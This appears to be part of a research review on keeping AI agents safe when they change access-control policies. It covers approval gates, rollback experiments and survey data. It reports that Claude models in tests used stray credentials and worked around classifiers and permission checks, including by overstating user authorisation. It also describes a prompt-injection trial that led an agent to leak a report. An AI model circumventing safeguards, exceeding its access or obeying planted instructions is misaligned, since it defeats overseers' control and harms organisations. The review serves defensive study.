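In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to write AWS policies without showing it any examples. In one experiment they gave it 100 lists of 35 to 180 requests and specified which requests each policy should allow. All 100 policies were syntactically correct, and on average they correctly allowed or denied 83.82 per cent of the requests.

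This average does not show which kind of error GPT-4 made. Each list contained 30 to 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to refuse. On a list with 90 requests to allow and 12 to refuse, a policy that allowed everything would score 88 per cent.

In another experiment, a software engineer described 47 policies in ordinary English, and GPT-4 wrote a new policy from each description. Vatsa and colleagues then used a solver to compare each new policy with the original. Most were "incomparable", meaning that the new policy allowed some requests that the original refused, and refused some that the original allowed. The researchers described these policies as too broad, but by their definition each would also have refused at least one request it should have allowed.

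Some of these errors may occur because the description leaves out exact names. If it mentions "the public bucket" without naming the storage bucket, GPT-4 has to guess the name, and a policy for the wrong bucket gives no access to the right one. In most cases, GPT-4 was more precise when the engineer used a structured notation with exact names.

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) avoided vague descriptions by having each model explain a policy in words and then, in a fresh conversation, rebuild it from that explanation alone. They used 587 AWS policies, which earlier researchers had produced by altering 41 policies from user forums. Most of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt 86.4 to 93.7 per cent of the policies with exactly the same meaning. Non-reasoning models managed 15.4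 to 45.8 per cent. Claude was an outlier among the reasoning models and scored lowest, at 36.0 per cent.

The reasoning models did worse at predicting what a policy would do. They had to predict whether each policy would allow or deny 20 requests, half of which it allowed. They were right 59.1 to 67.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At least for models of that generation, an agent's assurance that its new policy locks nobody out is weak evidence, and it is better to check with a solver.

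The rebuilding test recorded only whether two policies were equivalent, so its results again don't show whether a failed policy gave too much access or too little. Vatsa and colleagues also built a tool, PolicySummarizer, that separates the two by describing the resources that only the old policy gives access to and those that only the new one does. A reviewer could use it to see that somebody had lost access to a resource, but not who, because the summary leaves out the principals.

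### Repairing a faulty policy

In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) collected 282 broken AWS policies from a forum where people had asked for help with them. For each policy they generated requests, 60 per cent of which should be allowed and 40 per cent refused. Their program, also called CloudFix, uses an SMT solver to find the requests that a policy gets wrong and the statements responsible. A language model then rewrites the policy and the solver checks it again, for up to five rounds.

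| Requests the policy had to get right | Fully repaired with the solver's report | Fully repaired without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 54.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0% |

These results are for CodeLlama, the best of four small open models. With 30 requests, the other three fully repaired only 6.7 to 13.8 per cent of the policies. Because all four models are small, the rates are a poor guide to how today's largest models would do. Hall and colleagues chose small models partly because of hardware limits and partly so that organisations could keep their policies private.

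CloudFix distinguishes access wrongly allowed from access wrongly refused when it reports errors to the model, but the published accuracy combines them. Hall and colleagues describe failures of both kinds. Some repairs omitted a prohibition or a restriction on network addresses, which allows too much. Others replaced the intended principal with a different one, which can leave the right person without access.

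Accuracy also gives every request equal weight. A policy that gets 49 of 50 requests right scores 98 per cent, even if the one it gets wrong is the emergency account's request to edit the policy. When CloudFix runs out of rounds, it returns the best policy it has found. An organisation using CloudFix should therefore mark some requests as essential and reject any repair that fails one of them. Checking takes much less time than rewriting. With 50 requests, the solver took about four seconds on average, out of nearly 22 minutes for the whole repair.

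### Separate tests for too much and too little access

In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) came closer to measuring whether policies grant too little access. They had Claude translate 372 written access rules into Rego, the language of an open-source policy engine. In the simple version, Claude received one prompt per rule. In the structured version, a program had Claude first identify who may do what to which resource and under which conditions. The program then checked these details against the organisation's own list of names and sent any errors in the finished policy back for correction.

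A policy counted as correct only if it compiled, passed a style check, allowed a request that it should allow and refused one that it should refuse. The structured version produced a correct policy for 50.3 per cent of the rules, and the simple version for 15.3 per cent. Most of the simple version's failures were missing policies, because Claude produced a policy for only 77 of the 372 rules. In a system that refuses by default, a missing policy also means too little access.

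For those 77 rules, the simple version's policies failed to allow a legitimate request in 11 cases and failed to refuse an illegitimate one in 3. The structured version reduced these failures to 6 and 2. Both versions' policies more often gave too little access than too much, although Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy point out that tests of refusal are easier to pass, because breaking a single condition is enough for a request to be refused.

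The true rate of too little access may be higher, because when the test program prepares a request that should succeed, it fills in any missing details that the generated policy requires. If Claude wrongly added Tuesday's requirement for a managed device, the program would add a managed device to the test request, and the policy would pass. A test for lockout needs a request that the program cannot change to fit the policy, such as one from the emergency account on an unmanaged laptop.

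Errors on prohibitions gave too much access. Of eight rules that prohibited something, the simple version got three right and the structured version got seven. The simple version usually failed by leaving out the prohibition and relying on the system's default refusal, which has no effect if another policy allows the request. With only eight rules, these rates are very uncertain.

### A gate that grants one change at a time

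Some researchers have designed gates that do not depend on the agent getting its policies right. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, take away the agent's permanent permissions. The agent submits a proposal, and their system handles it in four steps:

1. It compiles a record of the proposed change, the current state of the affected resources, the policies that apply, the risk, and the most that the change may touch. He and Yu call this record a Justification Proof, although it is a structured file and not a mathematical proof.
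2. Seven evaluators examine the record. Two apply policies, two look for dependencies on other systems, and the others assess risk, simulate the change or refer it to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals and a high-risk one four.
3. If enough evaluators approve, the system issues a temporary credential for that action on that resource. For destructive actions it typically lasts five minutes.
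4. The system adds the proposal, the approvals and the outcome to an append-only log.

He and Yu argue that every high-stakes change passing through this system has a recorded justification, enough approvals, a credential no broader than the evaluators approved, and a complete log entry. They only sketch a proof, because the result follows almost directly from the order of the steps. The proof assumes that no change can bypass the system, that the cloud enforces the credential's limits, and that attackers have not taken over the evaluators or the log.

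The researchers tested a prototype on 10,000 synthetic changes in a simulated cloud, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked every unsafe change or referred it to a person. By comparison, a single policy check on an agent that kept its permanent permissions let through 336 unsafe changes, because the check used outdated information or lacked information about a dependency. Using several evaluators also helped. When the researchers fed the system 200 malformed evaluations, a single evaluator would have let 61 of those changes proceed.

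These results show that the prototype enforces its own rules. He and Yu do not claim that the rules are right, and their system would do little to prevent Tuesday's mistake unless somebody had written a rule against it. They report that each credential could alter only one resource, compared with an average of 450 under permanent permissions. But a sign-in policy is a single resource, so even a credential limited to that policy would have let the agent lock everybody out.

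Emergency changes also go through the gate, with different approval requirements. All 2,000 emergency requests in the test succeeded, but no scenario took the gate offline. An organisation would still need an emergency account that works without the gate.

### A gate that counts how often a permission is used

An organisation may want to limit how many times an agent can take an action, for example by allowing one deletion per ticket. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that such limits make permissions hard to revise. In its example, an agent has to delete object A and then object B. For each deletion, the system uses the first listed permission that fits and has not run out.

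| | First permission | Second permission | Agent deletes A | Agent then deletes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One deletion of B | One deletion of A | Allowed, using the second | Allowed, using the first |
| Revised | One deletion of A or B | One deletion of A | Allowed, using the first | Refused |

The revision only widened a permission, yet it blocks a legitimate job. It also lets the agent delete A twice. A check on individual requests would miss both problems, because the revised permissions allow each deletion on its own.

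Agenra is a policy language with a gate written in Lean. When somebody revises the permissions, the gate tries to prove that every sequence of calls allowed under the old permissions will still succeed. The proof matches each use of an old permission with a use of a new one, then applies induction along the sequence. It establishes a lower bound on access for whole jobs, whereas the bounds described earlier cover single requests.

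Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 revisions they wrote. It certified all 21 that preserved the legitimate jobs and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified revision can still be unsafe. In a task where an agent sends a report, raising the limit from one send to two preserved every job but allowed a second send, which the task prohibited.

The proofs cover the Lean core. Shivakumar and colleagues have to trust the Python program that translates policies and passes calls to the tools, as well as the declarations of what each tool does. They also assume that the gate handles one call at a time and that outside services respond the same way under the old and new permissions.

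Trials with language models showed how much a gate's protection depends on its policy. The researchers planted instructions to send a confidential report and ran each model 20 times. Without a gate, an open model called Qwen sent the report in 15 runs and another, Hermes, in one. Neither sent it when Agenra or a simpler hand-written guard was in place. But when the researchers replayed the recorded calls, Agenra allowed five that the hand-written guard refused, because Agenra's policy had no rule about where the text of a message came from. After the researchers added such a rule, Agenra refused all five.

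In Agenra, a call that fails still uses up its permission. This is sensible for sending a message, because the message may have gone out despite the error. But if the same kind of limit applied to an administrator restoring a policy, one network error could use up the only permission to fix the system.

### A gate that checks the agent's plan

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. In its example, an agent investigating a failed software release is allowed to select an unreviewed version, record a review, and direct customers to the selected version, but it must not direct customers to a version that has not been reviewed. A list of permitted actions cannot enforce this rule, because the request to direct customers looks the same whether or not a review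 took place.

In their system, a person first approves a contract that specifies the task's permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states and the resources the agent may use. Whenever the agent gives itself a new subgoal, the gate examines every registered way the agent could continue, and refuses the subgoal if any would break the contract. It checks each action again just before carrying it out. If the policy or the relevant state of the system has changed in the meantime, the gate suspends the task until it has rechecked the plan.

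Zhu and Wang prove, under eight assumptions, that the agent's actions always form a permitted sequence and never produce a forbidden state. Two of the assumptions are that no action bypasses the gate and that the gate's model of what each action does is accurate. They also trust the programs that store the contract, check plans, track the system's state, keep records and carry out actions. The proof does not show that the person approved a sensible contract or that the agent will ever finish.

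This design is the most promising of the three for preventing lockouts, because a contract can forbid a state such as "no emergency account can sign in". It also rechecks the plan after relevant changes, so it could prevent the two simultaneous removals of administrators described earlier. If a person repaired a policy halfway through the agent's task, the gate would suspend the task instead of letting the agent continue with its old plan.

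The tests involved no language model. Zhu and Wang wrote 48 pairs of cases, each with one acceptable plan and one that violated the contract. The gate let all the acceptable plans finish and stopped all the others before they reached a forbidden state. When the only check was a list of permitted actions, 33 of the 48 bad plans reached a forbidden state. A check on whole sequences of actions kept those 33 from doing so, but it still accepted 11 bad plans, most of which used extra resources or relied on outdated approvals.

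The gate must also be able to list the agent's options, so it blocks any plan with more than 64 subgoals or any subgoal with more than 256 possible continuations. An agent could write far more sign-in policies than that, so the example firm would have to restrict the agent to a fixed list of actions, as it would for the analysis of role rules.

| Gate | Time added | What ran in the test |
|---|---|---|
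| He and Yu | 58 milliseconds per decision on average; 171 at the 99th percentile | 10,000 synthetic cloud changes |
| Agenra | 70 to 142 milliseconds to check a revision; under 2 milliseconds more than a plain Python version for a job of 3 to 5 calls | 51 revisions; small applications for tasks such as sending reports and paying suppliers; trials with language models |
| Zhu and Wang | 0.08 milliseconds to check a new subgoal; 0.06 to authorise and record an action | 96 constructed cases |

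The timings are not directly comparable, since He and Yu's include calls to cloud services and the others were measured on single computers. In all three, though, the delay is negligible compared with the time a person would take to review the change.

He and Yu scored destructive changes and the completeness of their own log, but none of these experiments counted lockouts. A researcher could count them using a copy of a firm's settings. The agent would receive tickets like Tuesday's, and after each change a script would try to sign in with an emergency account and edit the sign-in policy. The lockout rate would be the share of tickets after which the script failed, and it could be measured with or without a gate.

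### How often agents use credentials from outside their task

Anthropic has measured how readily its models use stray credentials, which can let an agent bypass a gate. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, that it had deliberately weakened, and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports these rates:

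| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 per cent is large, but Anthropic would have needed tens of thousands of scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1 per cent from 3.3. The result also matters to customers who cannot get Mythos, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

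The 3 per cent rate combines credentials with files and depends on how Anthropic weakened the sandbox and what it left within reach, so it is not a reliable forecast for an organisation's own systems. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

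Anthropic also monitored real use of the earlier Mythos 5.1 inside the company and reported rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Together these cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task each time and had no separate goal of its own.

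This figure is not comparable with the sandbox rates, because a completion is a single response from the model and one job may require hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01 per cent and violations occurred independently, about 5 per cent of jobs with 500 responses would include at least one. Violations probably cluster in a few difficult jobs, which would lower that share, but monitoring counts only the violations it detects, so the true rate could be higher.

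## Experiments on undoing what an agent did

A gate can block only the changes that somebody thought to forbid. An organisation could instead let the agent act and reverse whatever turns out wrong. If it could reverse every action, it would need to forbid very few. Reversals already seem common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

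### An agent that undoes its own failed repairs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Separate agents detect the fault, diagnose it and change the system, and another undoes changes that made things worse. Each attempted repair is a batch of at most 20 commands:

1. The system records its current state.
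2. The repairing agent runs the commands, and the system adds each change to a list.
3. The system compares a severity score from before and after. The score combines alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.
4. If the score has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent works back through the list, most recent change first.

Chen and colleagues use induction to prove that severity after each batch never exceeds its starting level. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a batch restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS refuses any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

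STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents on two sets of test faults. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try another. They acknowledge that perfect undo is not practical for every change in a cloud system, especially changes that involve outside services.

STRATUS would probably have kept Tuesday's sign-in policy at the example firm. A lockout doesn't necessarily trigger an alert or make a machine unhealthy, so the severity score might not have changed. An organisation that relies on undo still has to define what counts as damage, as it would for a gate.

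### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose a common scale for how far an action can be undone, with a suggested rule for each class.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify somebody |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
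| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can reverse the result or make up for it | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets the three requirements for exact restoration described earlier: a full copy was saved, the agent can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised action counts as R4.

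Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0. Of the other 203, which do change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. If these labels are right, the argument for relying on undo does not apply to most of those 203 tools.

Suppliers can label their tools as, for example, read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted those labels to their scale for 481 tools, and the results differed from their own classifications for 118. The suppliers' labels implied a stricter class for 85 tools and a looser one for 33. Suppliers had labelled ten tools read-only that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4.

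Neither set of labels is a reliable standard for judging the other. Waghmare and Sufi drafted theirs with AI assistance, and Sufi, the only reviewer, rated 148 tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Agreement was worst for R1, where Sufi confirmed one of the 31 labels. An R1 label lets an agent make changes without asking, so an organisation should test the undo before relying on one.

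Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, to find out when a gate would have required approval. They compared this gate with a simpler rule that requires approval before every write.

| | Gate based on the classes | Ask before every write |
|---|---|---|
| Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | 1,904 | 1,895 |
| Harmful actions paused, out of 29 linked to an attack | 29 | 18 |

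The gate paused more harmful actions because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data the agent had already read. Without that assumption, it also paused 18 harmful actions. The gate did not reduce the number of approval requests, and saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one request from the ordinary runs. A replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, but these results do not support the hope that knowing which actions are reversible will greatly reduce the number people must approve.

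### What it costs to refuse actions that have no undo

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how a stricter rule affects an agent's work. Their gate looks up each proposed action in a hand-written catalogue of undo actions and tries to build a sequence that would reverse it, given the system's current state. It scores the sequence by its least reversible step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8 out of 1.

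They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. With the gate, the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18, but the two that had done best there without the gate got worse. One of those two, gpt-oss-120B, also fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. The scores measure only completed tasks, so they can't be used to judge whether the gate prevented enough harm to justify the lower scores.

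Some security work has to be irreversible. People destroy a leaked key so that nobody can use it again, and a gate that allowed only reversible actions would block them from doing so. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends a milder rule, that organisations identify in advance the actions they cannot compensate for and require explicit authorisation for them.

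### Applying the classes to access control

Waghmare and Sufi give all changes to access and credentials the same label, R3, but they did not test any of them. These changes differ from one another when judged by Waghmare and Sufi's own three requirements.

| Action | Who can restore the earlier setting? | What may remain changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a role for ten minutes | Anyone who manages roles | Whatever the holder read, and any accounts or keys the holder created |
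| Remove one of three administrators | Either of the other two | Usually nothing |
| Remove the last administrator | Nobody on the staff | Nobody can assign roles or repair policies |
| Rotate a key, meaning replace it with a new one | An administrator, if the old key still exists | Programs that still use the old key may fail |
| Disable a log for an hour | Anyone who manages the log | The log has no entries for that hour |
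| Delete a key permanently | Nobody, unless a copy exists | Nobody can read data encrypted with that key |

Suppose the example firm's agent gives a contractor access to the payroll file at 10:00 and withdraws it at 10:10. The permissions are back to what they were at 9:59, but the contractor may have downloaded the file. The agent cannot predict at 10:00 whether the contractor will open the file, so the firm should classify the grant by what it makes available.

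The staff also cannot undo the removal of the last administrator, but for a different reason. None of them has permission to restore the old list of administrators, even if a backup contains it and no outsider has acted on the change. As with Tuesday's policy, the agent may still be able to reverse the change.

Waghmare and Sufi's rules would treat this removal the same as the removal of one administrator out of three, because they depend on the tool and the details of the request, not on how many administrators will remain. An organisation that uses the classes therefore still needs a check that people's access does not fall below a minimum.

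### Restoring an old state can destroy newer work

Waghmare and Sufi tested how well undo works when somebody else has made a change after the agent. In the file trials, an agent edited a file, and sometimes a person edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Method | Nobody edited the file later | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
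|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Original restored | Later edit lost | Later edit lost |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged | Original restored | Stopped, both edits kept | Stopped, both edits kept |
| Merge the versions | Original restored | Only the agent's edit removed | Stopped, both edits kept |

Trials with Git and a small database had similar results. In Git, a colleague saved a newer version after the agent's, and a standard undo command then removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. In the database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared only the original and final states would not have detected the loss.

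A safer method restored the old value only if the agent's value was still in place. This preserved later edits to other rows and stopped if somebody had changed the same row. The trials covered 48 combinations for files and 16 scenarios for Git and the database. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

### How a rollback revives a revoked permission

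If the example firm restores the daily backup of its access control settings after the agent makes a mistake, it may undo a revocation made since that backup.

| Time | Event | Contractor has access? | Bob is an administrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | The system makes the daily backup | Yes | Yes |
| 9:00 | Alice ends the contractor's access | No | Yes |
| 11:00 | The agent wrongly removes Bob's role | No | No |
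| 12:00 | Alice restores the backup | Yes | Yes |

The restoration repairs the agent's mistake but also undoes Alice's decision. A rule against restoring any permission revoked since the backup would keep the contractor out, but it would also stop Bob from getting his role back. To tell the two revocations apart, Alice needs a log that identifies the agent separately from people. She can then keep her own revocations and reverse the agent's. She should review the agent's revocations first, because it may have made some correctly in response to a ticket. Before applying a backup, the system should list every permission the backup would add.

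Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that keep information from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, they warn that recovery can grant a revoked permission again or send a payment twice. Only 27 of the 435 works they examined offered any form of rollback, and that count combines three abilities: restoring the agent's stored information, unwinding a partly finished job, and undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest.

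The survey covers research, not every product on the market. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar gap in 63 public sources, including research papers and technical documents. Records of what agents did were clearly visible in 37 of them and ways to recover in only two, although developers may have recovery features they have not described publicly.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes two rules for any restoration. It must not repeat an irreversible action, and a used-up credential must stay used up. The second rule matters for one-time approvals. If a manager approves a single change and the agent makes it, restoring the agent's earlier state could make the approval look unused. In one experiment with a coding agent, all ten restorations led to a duplicate action, while ten runs without a restoration produced none.

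### Snapshots do not cover outside services

Restoring a snapshot can be fast. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back an agent's workspace over 15 trials. Some agents take snapshots automatically. Wu and colleagues describe an agent called Hermes. When its snapshot feature is switched on, it saves a project's files before editing them or running a command it recognises as destructive. By default it keeps at most 20 snapshots per project and leaves out files larger than 10 megabytes.

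These snapshots contain the agent's files, but an outside service usually stores the sign-in policy. PocketOS's agent deleted data held by Railway, so a snapshot of the agent's workspace would not have restored that data.

Wu and colleagues give an example in which an agent requests a new credential from a cloud service and fails before recording it. After a rollback, the agent has no record of the request and makes it again. It then manages the second credential, while the first stays active but untracked. After any rollback, staff should therefore compare the restored records with the service's list of accounts and keys.

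Wu and colleagues found that recording each action, whether before or after taking it, does not reliably prevent an agent from making errors after a restoration. They built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. After a restoration, 90 workflows failed when the agent acted first and 93 failed when it recorded first. In each failure, the agent repeated an action it had already taken or skipped one it had never taken.

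The researchers interrupted the agents at the worst moment, so these failure rates do not represent everyday use. In a broader test, restoration left an unrecorded outside effect in only 2.3 per cent of 1,735 runs, but few of the tasks involved lasting changes to outside services.

### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may still produce an acceptable one. For example, a company can refund a payment or replace a leaked password. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out an agent's reversible actions immediately and compensates for them in reverse order if the job fails. The system holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until the rest of the job is ready to be finalized.

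In one test, researchers made 30 per cent of an agent's tool calls fail during simulated shop work. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57 per cent) without leaving errors behind, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for six alternatives. But restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work succeeded in 16 of 30 (53 per cent), so Atomix's compensation had no clear advantage over that method.

Atomix did better with irreversible actions. It released all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. It delayed the emails rather than reversing them, so the result supports prevention. The result also depends on someone having classified the action correctly. A system could similarly delay an administering agent's requests to destroy keys until the rest of the job had succeeded.

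Undoing a change this way also requires choosing the right compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for relying on a language model to find that action and its inputs, because the model can get either wrong. STRATUS avoids this risk because its undo agent works through the recorded changes mechanically.

### Changes that stop halfway

An agent may fail, or staff may switch it off, while it is making a change. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could finish a job correctly after an interruption, using two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four workflows. The table shows success rates for runs in which the agent could do the job when it was not interrupted.

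| Method | Interrupted before the change | Interrupted partway through | Interrupted after the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with an identifier that lets the service detect repeats | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

All the successes with half-finished changes came from one workflow, in which the agent could see that the new part of a cloud service already existed and then finish the job. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked the work. Sah and colleagues conclude that recovery requires permission to repair a half-finished change as well as the ability to inspect it. For access control, this means an emergency account needs permission to finish or reverse whatever the agent leaves incomplete.

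The identifiers helped little because many of the services ignored them. In a separate test of 12 workflows interrupted just before confirmation, the success rate rose from 33 to 97 per cent when every service recognised repeated requests. An organisation can get this improvement by using services that do this, without a better agent.

Despite its name, UndoBench measures whether agents finish interrupted jobs, not whether they can reverse completed ones. Sah and colleagues left out snapshots because nobody can take one of a remote cloud or payment service. They also left out compensating actions because the agents had no ready-made undo steps.

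An organisation can also reduce the harm from an interruption by choosing the order of the steps. If the example firm's agent has to move the administrators to a new group, it should add them to the new group and confirm that they can sign in before it removes them from the old one. If the agent stops halfway, the administrators will belong to both groups and can finish the move themselves.

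## Human approval and audit in practice

Checks and undo systems need somebody to define damage in advance, but a person who reviews each change can also object to problems nobody thought to define. Microsoft built its agent for sign-in policies around such reviews, and its documentation describes what the approver decides and what the agent does alone.

### Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent

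Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps in an organisation's sign-in policies, such as new employees whom no policy covers, and suggests changes. It runs once a day and can also run after somebody changes an active policy. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, by default the agent cannot create even report-only policies, which block nobody, but an administrator can change this. The agent could previously create report-only policies by default, and Microsoft's overview still describes the old default, so a firm should check its own setting.

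| What the agent does | What an administrator has to approve |
|---|---|
| Reads policies and suggests changes | Nothing, once the agent is on |
| Creates a report-only policy | Each policy, unless an administrator has changed the default |
| Edits an existing policy | Each suggestion |
| Turns on a new policy | Each policy |
| Moves a gradual rollout to its next phase | Each phase |
| Returns a policy to report-only mode when too many sign-ins fail during a rollout | Nothing |
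| Adds people to a group that must sign in with passkeys (preview) | The whole campaign, once |
| Carries out a change from a ServiceNow ticket (preview) | The ticket, in ServiceNow |

Ten of the agent account's eleven permissions are read-only, and the other, judging by its name, lets it create report-only policies. With these permissions alone, the agent could not have made Tuesday's change at the example firm, whatever output its model produced. The changes in the last two rows of the table require more than these permissions, and Microsoft's list does not show which account makes them.

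Microsoft's *Deploy passkey adoption campaigns with the Conditional Access Optimization Agent (Preview)* describes an agent that gets people to register passkeys, which are sign-in credentials that resist phishing. It targets administrators by default. After one approval, the agent runs every day, reminds people to register, and adds those who are ready to a group whose policy requires passkeys. The policy starts in report-only mode, but once somebody turns it on, later additions to the group presumably take effect without further approval. The agent does not check that the organisation has enabled passkeys for these people. Larmet's forum post described a similar requirement that locked out every top-level administrator. Ending a campaign does not reverse changes the agent has already made.

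With the ServiceNow feature, anyone who can approve the tickets can change the sign-in policy, so the firm has to guard that permission as carefully as its administrator roles.

Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how an AI agent can bring a report-only policy that covers all users into effect in five phases. The agent assigns groups to the phases, starting with those it predicts the policy will affect least. An administrator reviews the plan, starts it and decides when to move to the next phase. If the policy blocks more than 10 per cent of sign-ins in any phase, the agent stops the rollout and returns the policy to report-only mode.

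This safeguard restores access without requiring a locked-out person to sign in. Its phases apply only to report-only policies, so they did not cover Tuesday's change, which was to a policy that was already active. Otherwise the safeguard would probably have caught the device requirement early, because most of the firm's machines were not enrolled. The threshold can also miss a policy that blocks only a small group. If the firm has 500 employees, blocking just the three administrators and two emergency accounts will probably affect about 1 per cent of sign-ins.

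The agent warns about policies that have no exceptions and recommends excluding emergency accounts, but an administrator can still turn on a policy without the exclusions. Microsoft's *Review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* lists what the approver can look at before deciding: the agent's reasoning, the changed settings, the people affected, and a graph of the policy's likely impact based on sign-ins. The graph will show almost nothing about emergency accounts, because nobody signs in with them between drills.

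The agent also searches for users whom no multifactor policy covers, so it could suggest covering an emergency account that the firm has excluded from all those policies. The firm can give the agent written instructions to leave these accounts alone, but they are only part of its prompt and do not restrict it the way a permission would. In December, Microsoft (2026) described a second agent, also in preview, whose recommended policy for administrators excludes emergency accounts from the start.

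Some of Microsoft's changes need no approval from customers. Marcussen (2026), in *MC1507808*, warned customers that Microsoft had created a sign-in policy in their systems and run it in report-only mode for 30 days. Microsoft would switch the policy on in the week of 28 October unless they acted, so an administrator who missed the notice would have had new sign-in rules by default.

### What the surveys asked

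News reports in October 2026 described a survey by Illumio, which sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other. In the survey, 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49 per cent could audit every action. Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

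*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of respondents to Illumio's survey said AI now decided and acted alone in cases that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. This finding is narrower than the headline, because a firm that lets an agent close routine alerts could truthfully agree even if people still approve every change to permissions. A question closer to access control found that 26 per cent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access unsupervised, though some of them may not allow it in practice.

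Survey answers on auditing depended heavily on the question. In Illumio's survey, 84 per cent of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Salt Security, another security company, found that 12.5 per cent fully tracked their agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*. The two surveys differ in wording and respondents, so neither gives a reliable estimate for organisations in general, but both suggest that incomplete audit records are common.

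Other surveys give some idea of what happens after an agent makes a mistake:

- Salt Security found that 17.5 per cent of organisations could interrupt agents automatically.
- Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and bots, surveyed 300 business leaders. Only 26 per cent were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, an article by an outside contributor to VentureBeat.
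- Trellix, which sells threat detection, surveyed 600 heads of information security. Detection and response took 15 hours on average, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, reported.
- The research firm EMA found that 65 per cent of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

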